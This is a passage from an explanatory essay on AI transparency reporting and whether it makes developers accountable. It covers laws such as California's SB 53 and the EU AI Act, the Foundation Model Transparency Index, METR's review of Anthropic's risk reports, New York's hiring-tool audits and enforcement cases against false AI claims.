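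In 2026 Anthropic also began reporting annually on its progress towards its charter. In the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". The foreword mostly describes benefits, such as help with an Ebola outbreak, so this report is more like Google's than the risk reports are.

### From voluntary to required

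Companies that report voluntarily choose their own format. Stanford CRFM (2025), a research centre that scores AI developers on their openness, collected reports on 13 developers in December 2025. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers had to write the other six, including the one on Anthropic. Laws and international agreements now set some common requirements.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice | G7 Hiroshima framework |
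|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the largest models, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the most powerful | Any developer of advanced AI that volunteers |
| What they publish | A report with each new model and, if they are large, a safety framework | A summary of the training data and, under the code, some safety summaries | Answers to a questionnaire |
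| What only officials see | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Technical documentation, full safety frameworks and model reports | Nothing |
| Who checks | The state's attorney general can take a company to court | The European Commission's AI Office | Nobody audits the answers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

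California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. When a developer releases a new model, it has to publish the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. They also have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

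Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework or for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This makes some promises binding, which gives companies a reason to keep them but also to promise less. Companies can also separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Anthropic's policy, for example, uses its own definition of catastrophic risk, and other documents cover SB 53's requirements.

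SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A biased hiring system is unlikely to meet this definition, however many applicants it wrongs. April could learn from the published report whether the developer intended its model for hiring, but not much else.

Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the act whether or not they sign. Most of the leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta therefore has to show its compliance in some other way, as does xAI for the duties that chapter doesn't cover. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2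 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The public never sees much of the information that the EU requires from AI developers. Developers give technical documentation to the AI Office when it asks, and less information to companies that build products on their models. Those that signed the safety chapter send the AI Office a full report on each of their most powerful models, but need to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce serious risks. This arrangement suits regulators, who can read details that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish, and the software company behind Herbert's hiring system, which can learn about the language model it builds on.

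A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could face an EU fine of up to $300 million. In California it would risk $1 million for each violation, or 0.01% of its revenue. Bad publicity may therefore worry it more than the California fine.

The Hiroshima framework grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, govern themselves and handle incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, posts the answers online. In a 28-page response that links to many of its own documents, Google explains how it tests systems before they leave development and writes that its evaluations "primarily focus on known risks". The common questions make companies' methods easier to compare, but a company can describe its tests accurately without disclosing that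 a product failed them.

### Reports for investors

Investors can punish a company by selling its shares, but they need to know what has gone wrong. In the United States, listed companies announce major events in a filing called an 8-K. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues examined more than 7,800 of these filings that concerned AI in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025) and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. They propose a separate item for AI incidents, modelled on a 2023 rule for cyberattacks. An advisory committee of the US securities regulator discussed a similar problem in December 2025. According to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), the committee criticised "a lack of consistency" in its draft, saying that this makes it hard for investors to compare companies.

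Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, wants companies to solve this with the reporting standards they already use. Its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft, suggests what companies should report about AI under four headings: governance, strategy, the management of risks and impacts, and metrics and targets. It creates no new duties. The recommendations are for any company that develops or uses AI, so they would apply to the bank and Herbert's employer as well as the developers.

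Some of the suggested questions are directly about responsibility. Who on the board oversees AI? Which executive is responsible for each risk, and does a failure affect her performance review? How do contracts divide liability between the company, its suppliers and its customers? How much of the company's revenue comes from high-risk uses such as employment decisions? If a bank answered these questions, it would be much easier to identify the executive who chose the system that scored the bakery owner.

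Information belongs in a company's report if it is material, meaning that leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. The main readers of financial reports are investors and lenders. A bank's wrongful refusal of a loan to one bakery will never matter to them, but a pattern of such refusals might once it leads to a lawsuit. Reports on a company's social impact also consider effects on people, so they could include the pattern even if it cost the bank nothing.

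An annex matches each kind of document to its readers. It lists regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers as the main users of system cards, while investors rely more on financial filings. Affected individuals are not among the annex's six audiences, although civil society groups might speak for them. The recommendations would still help these individuals in one respect, because they call for companies to describe how people can complain and obtain a remedy.

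In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that a company should first decide who will read a report and what decision it should inform. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to most investors. They also want companies to report on a regular schedule, use the same methods every year, and organise the information so that readers can compare companies. The article discloses that both have an interest in the matter: Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant with Partnership on AI as a client.

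Their argument is still convincing, because Google's 350 exercises and Anthropic's 1,197 flagged conversations measure different things, and nobody can tell from them which company is more careful. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) gives an idea of how much work a comparison now takes. Two researchers at Partnership on AI went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to establish what 13 developers had disclosed about the effects of their models.

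Companies that report on a regular schedule may save bad news for the next edition. Anthropic's filters were off until April 2026, and the risk report that explained this appeared in August. Serious incidents need a separate deadline measured in days, like California's.

Uniform methods are also difficult to maintain while the technology is changing quickly. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic rewrote two of the thresholds it uses to judge its models. One had covered AI that could "significantly help" people to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for rare human experts. The change may be justified, but a reader who sees that the models have not reached the threshold could easily miss that the threshold has changed. When companies change an accounting method, they generally have to restate the previous year's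 figures so that investors can compare the two years. AI companies that change a threshold could likewise judge each new model by both the old and new versions in at least one report.

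## Has transparency reporting made companies answerable?

Bovens divides accountability into three stages. A company must inform people about its conduct, a forum must be able to question the company, and the company must risk some consequence if its answers are poor. Transparency reporting has so far done much more for the first stage than for the other two. A reader may notice that an AI company has changed one of its thresholds, but the company doesn't have to explain the change to her.

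### Scoring companies on openness

The longest record of what AI companies disclose comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on, like the language model inside Herbert's hiring system. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, hopes the index's scores will push companies to disclose more and help policymakers regulate them.

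*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 items, with a point for each adequate disclosure. It was published in December 2025 and was still the latest edition a year later. Two researchers scored each company separately on every item and agreed in 89.4% of cases. They discussed the rest and then sent each company its draft score. The companies' corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by nearly ten points.

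| Part of the index | Items | Example | Average points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went into the model | 34 | The five largest sources of licensed data | 9.2 |
| The model and its release | 30 | Results of risk tests, published when the model comes out | 13.8 |
| Use and effects | 36 | How the company enforces its rules for users | 17.8 |

A point shows only that a company disclosed something, even if the information was unflattering. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in any edition, but it could have earned that score with a model that ranked job applicants unfairly. At the low end, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

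The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 items as the first edition, but the researchers asked companies for reports instead of only searching public documents. At least part of the 2024 rise was real, because companies used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 items each.

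The drop in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine items unchanged. They wrote 55 new ones and revised the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do, such as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained the model to have.

The 2025 edition also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged less than 22, and did not include the top scorer of 2024, which had scored 85. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of about six points rather than 17. Among these nine, Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained enough to offset much of the loss.

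The headline figures therefore exaggerate the decline, and the stricter items could explain the rest. Evidence of lost openness is stronger in particular cases. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it did not.

Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 supplied a report, but only 30% agreed to in 2025. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do so. Changes to the scoring cannot explain these refusals, which matter for both the first and second stages of accountability.

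The 2025 scores describe models that companies had chosen by May of that year, before the reporting duties in California and the EU took effect, so they cannot show whether those laws have helped. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model, so outsiders could not estimate how many applicants like April it was helping to assess.

### An outsider with access

Someone who reads a company's public risk report can check whether the argument makes sense, but not whether the company left something out. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, could check both for Anthropic's August 2026 report because it had also seen the private version.

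METR examined the section of Anthropic's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research leaves less time to find out whether the next model is safe, so Anthropic's policy sets a threshold, which the company reaches if AI plausibly makes its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up this work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible.

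In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

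The difference between 1.97 and 2 is numerically trivial, but the public wording put the company on the safe side of its own threshold and left out its doubts. Nothing in that wording was clearly false, so readers could not have discovered the problem without seeing the other version.

METR also made its own estimate, which Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Other ways of analysing the test results gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power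 did not explain it.

In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because doing some tasks faster does not make the company's models improve 12 times faster. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

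The House of Commons committee on business and science then tried to see the evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November 2026. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", she wrote, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

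Anthropic's worry is reasonable, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. But it does not justify withholding everything from everyone. Anthropic, which wanted the secrecy, also decided how much to keep secret, whereas in the Austrian credit-scoring case that decision was for an authority or a court.

The terms of outside review have improved within a year. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic then announced that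 it would give METR access similar to an employee's. The company also wants its evaluators to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially.

This is far more scrutiny than most AI companies accept. But Anthropic chose its examiner, whereas a bank cannot choose its supervisor in this way. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for data, and it controlled what the public saw.

METR's reports did help other people compare Anthropic's conduct with its promises. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued from the published report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. That week Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing,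 Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing does not prove that METR's work led Anthropic to change its position. The threshold is also part of a voluntary policy, so Anthropic largely decides what follows from crossing it.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has tried to make employers publish information that would directly help job candidates. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of it. They must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

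The main figure in such an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{share of the group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group that it selects}}$$

Suppose Herbert's system shortlists 20% of white men, the group with the highest rate, and 12% of Black women. The ratio for Black women is 12 divided by 20, or 0.6. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The audit must cover combinations of sex and race, so it could reveal a bias against Black women that would not appear in separate figures for women and for Black applicants.

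The city's law does not stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.6. But if the employer published that ratio, April could use it in a discrimination claim as statistical evidence, which a single applicant usually can't get. This gives the employer a strong reason not to publish it.

Few employers published audits. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The researchers call this result "null compliance" because the absence of an audit shows neither that an employer obeyed the law nor that it broke it. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer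 that says a person makes the real decisions can choose to publish nothing, and an outsider cannot tell whether it is right.

The city agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law did little to check whether companies were complying. The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work and concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

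The agency had received only two complaints in two years. This does not show that the law was working, because an applicant who never received a notice does not know that a tool assessed her and so has no reason to complain. An agency that enforces the law only in response to complaints will miss the employers that disclose least.

The penalties are also low, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts separately, so the fines could add up, but only if somebody detects the violation. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 may prefer a small chance of a fine to giving every rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit.

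Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Law firms and consultants now expect stricter enforcement, but their expectation is weak evidence because they sell advice to worried employers, and the promise to investigate has not yet given any applicant an answer. Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer there can be held responsible for what its tool does, whether or not it has published anything.

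### What happens when a company's claims are false

Regulators can punish a company for lying about AI without a special AI law. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, settled cases against two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. One of them, Delphia, had told people that it fed its clients' data into a model that predicted which companies would do well. It admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that this was untrue, but continued to make similar claims. Delphia paid $225,000, and the other firm, Global Predictions, paid $175,000.

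Another case concerns the kind of figure that appears in model cards. IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, advertised that its product had no gender or racial bias. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, alleged that the company had no evidence for this. The settlement forbids IntelliVision to make such claims without proper testing, but includes no fine.

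Pieces Technologies sold Texas hospitals a system that summarises patients' records, and advertised that it produced fewer than one "severe hallucination", or serious fabrication, per 100,000 summaries. The state's attorney general investigated and concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but in September 2024 it agreed to tell customers what such figures mean and how it calculates them. It paid no fine, but the agreement is still useful because a hospital can now ask what counts as "severe" before it relies on the number.

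These cases show that a published statement can have consequences, but only if it is specific enough to be false. If IntelliVision had written only that it "takes fairness seriously", the FTC would have had little basis for a case. A company that publishes no figures for bias is at even less risk, unless another law requires them. Prosecuting false claims should therefore make disclosures more truthful, but it may also make them rarer and vaguer. California's SB 53 reduces this problem for catastrophic risks by requiring disclosures as well as penalising false ones.

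Readers of the advertisements could not have discovered most of this on their own. SEC examiners learned what Delphia was doing because they had the legal power to inspect the firm, and its published claims gave them something to test.

### Seeing is not the same as controlling

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford described many of these difficulties in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They question the old idea that people can govern something once they can see how it works, and they set out ten limits on what transparency can achieve.

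The most important limit for April is that transparency may have no connection to power. Exposure works by shaming a company or prompting someone to act, so it changes little if the company does not care what readers think and they cannot do anything to it. If Herbert's employer published a ratio of 0.6 and no applicant could afford a lawyer, the employer could keep using the system.

Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency places the burden on individuals to find the information, understand it and make better choices. This might work for someone choosing between two phones, but a job applicant cannot choose which software an employer uses, and someone who needs work may apply even if she distrusts it.

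Disclosure can even help conceal things if a company releases so much material that readers miss what matters. Anthropic's August report may be an innocent example. The Next Web noted that most press coverage led with the company's higher rating for the risk of misaligned models. It considered the eleven months without biological-weapons filters more serious, but the very long report covered them in its fourth section.

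Ananny and Crawford would look across a system as well as inside it, to see how the people, organisations and software work together and who has the power to change the arrangement. This is good advice for April's case, because the employment-gap deduction, the higher cut-off and Herbert's 20-second review all contributed to her rejection, and all were outside the language model.

Some critics suspect that companies publish reports mainly for publicity, and the Transparency Index offers some support for this. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, which also help to sell the models. Only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out, and only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. They also suggest that large companies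 want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little to gain from reaching the top. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle.

Publicity does not fully explain why companies publish these reports, since a company that wanted only good press would hardly have revealed that its filters had been off for eleven months. Even a report written for publicity can be useful if it contains facts that other people can check or use against the company.

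### What outsiders have done with the information

Defenders of transparency reply that most readers do not have to act on a disclosure, as long as a few capable ones do. Those few might find errors, go to court or write better laws.

The best evidence on finding errors comes from facial analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru published the results and named the companies. The following year Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos.

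| Company | In the first test? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Face++ | Yes | 35% | 4% |
| IBM | Yes | 35% | 17% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31% |
| Kairos | No | – | 23% |

All three companies in the first test had improved, and the two companies not in that test made more errors than any of them. This suggests that public criticism had an effect, but five companies are too few to be conclusive, and the first three might have been about to improve anyway. It is also better evidence for testing by outsiders than for company reports. Buolamwini and Gebru could buy access to the services and test them without the companies disclosing anything, but no outsider can send a thousand test applications through Herbert's system and see the scores.

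Disclosures have also helped people in court. When Judge Lin let Derek Mobley's discrimination case against Workday go ahead, one question was whether the software took part in hiring decisions. She cited Workday's website, which advertised that its product could automatically move candidates forward or reject them. The company had presumably written this to attract customers, but it helped Mobley show that employers had delegated part of hiring to the software. To prove discrimination, he still needs data that Workday does not publish.

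The influence on legislation is harder to measure. Wan and colleagues report that the EU AI Act's transparency rules for general-purpose models, and a bill in the US Congress, drew on the first edition of their index. They are not neutral judges of their own influence, and many other people were pressing for such rules. But a list of 100 specific disclosures, some of which companies were already making, plausibly helped lawmakers decide what they could reasonably demand. Similarly, some companies published risk thresholds voluntarily, and lawmakers in the US and EU have since required large developers to set and disclose them.

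Disclosure rules can also make it easier to see when they are failing, as happened in New York. Because employers had to post their audits publicly, students could count how few had done so, and state auditors could check the city's work against the same websites. Outsiders would have found it much harder to discover that hardly anyone was complying if the audits had gone only to the agency. Companies can refuse to answer a researcher's questionnaire, as 16 of the 23 did in 2025, but they cannot safely ignore a legal duty that somebody enforces.
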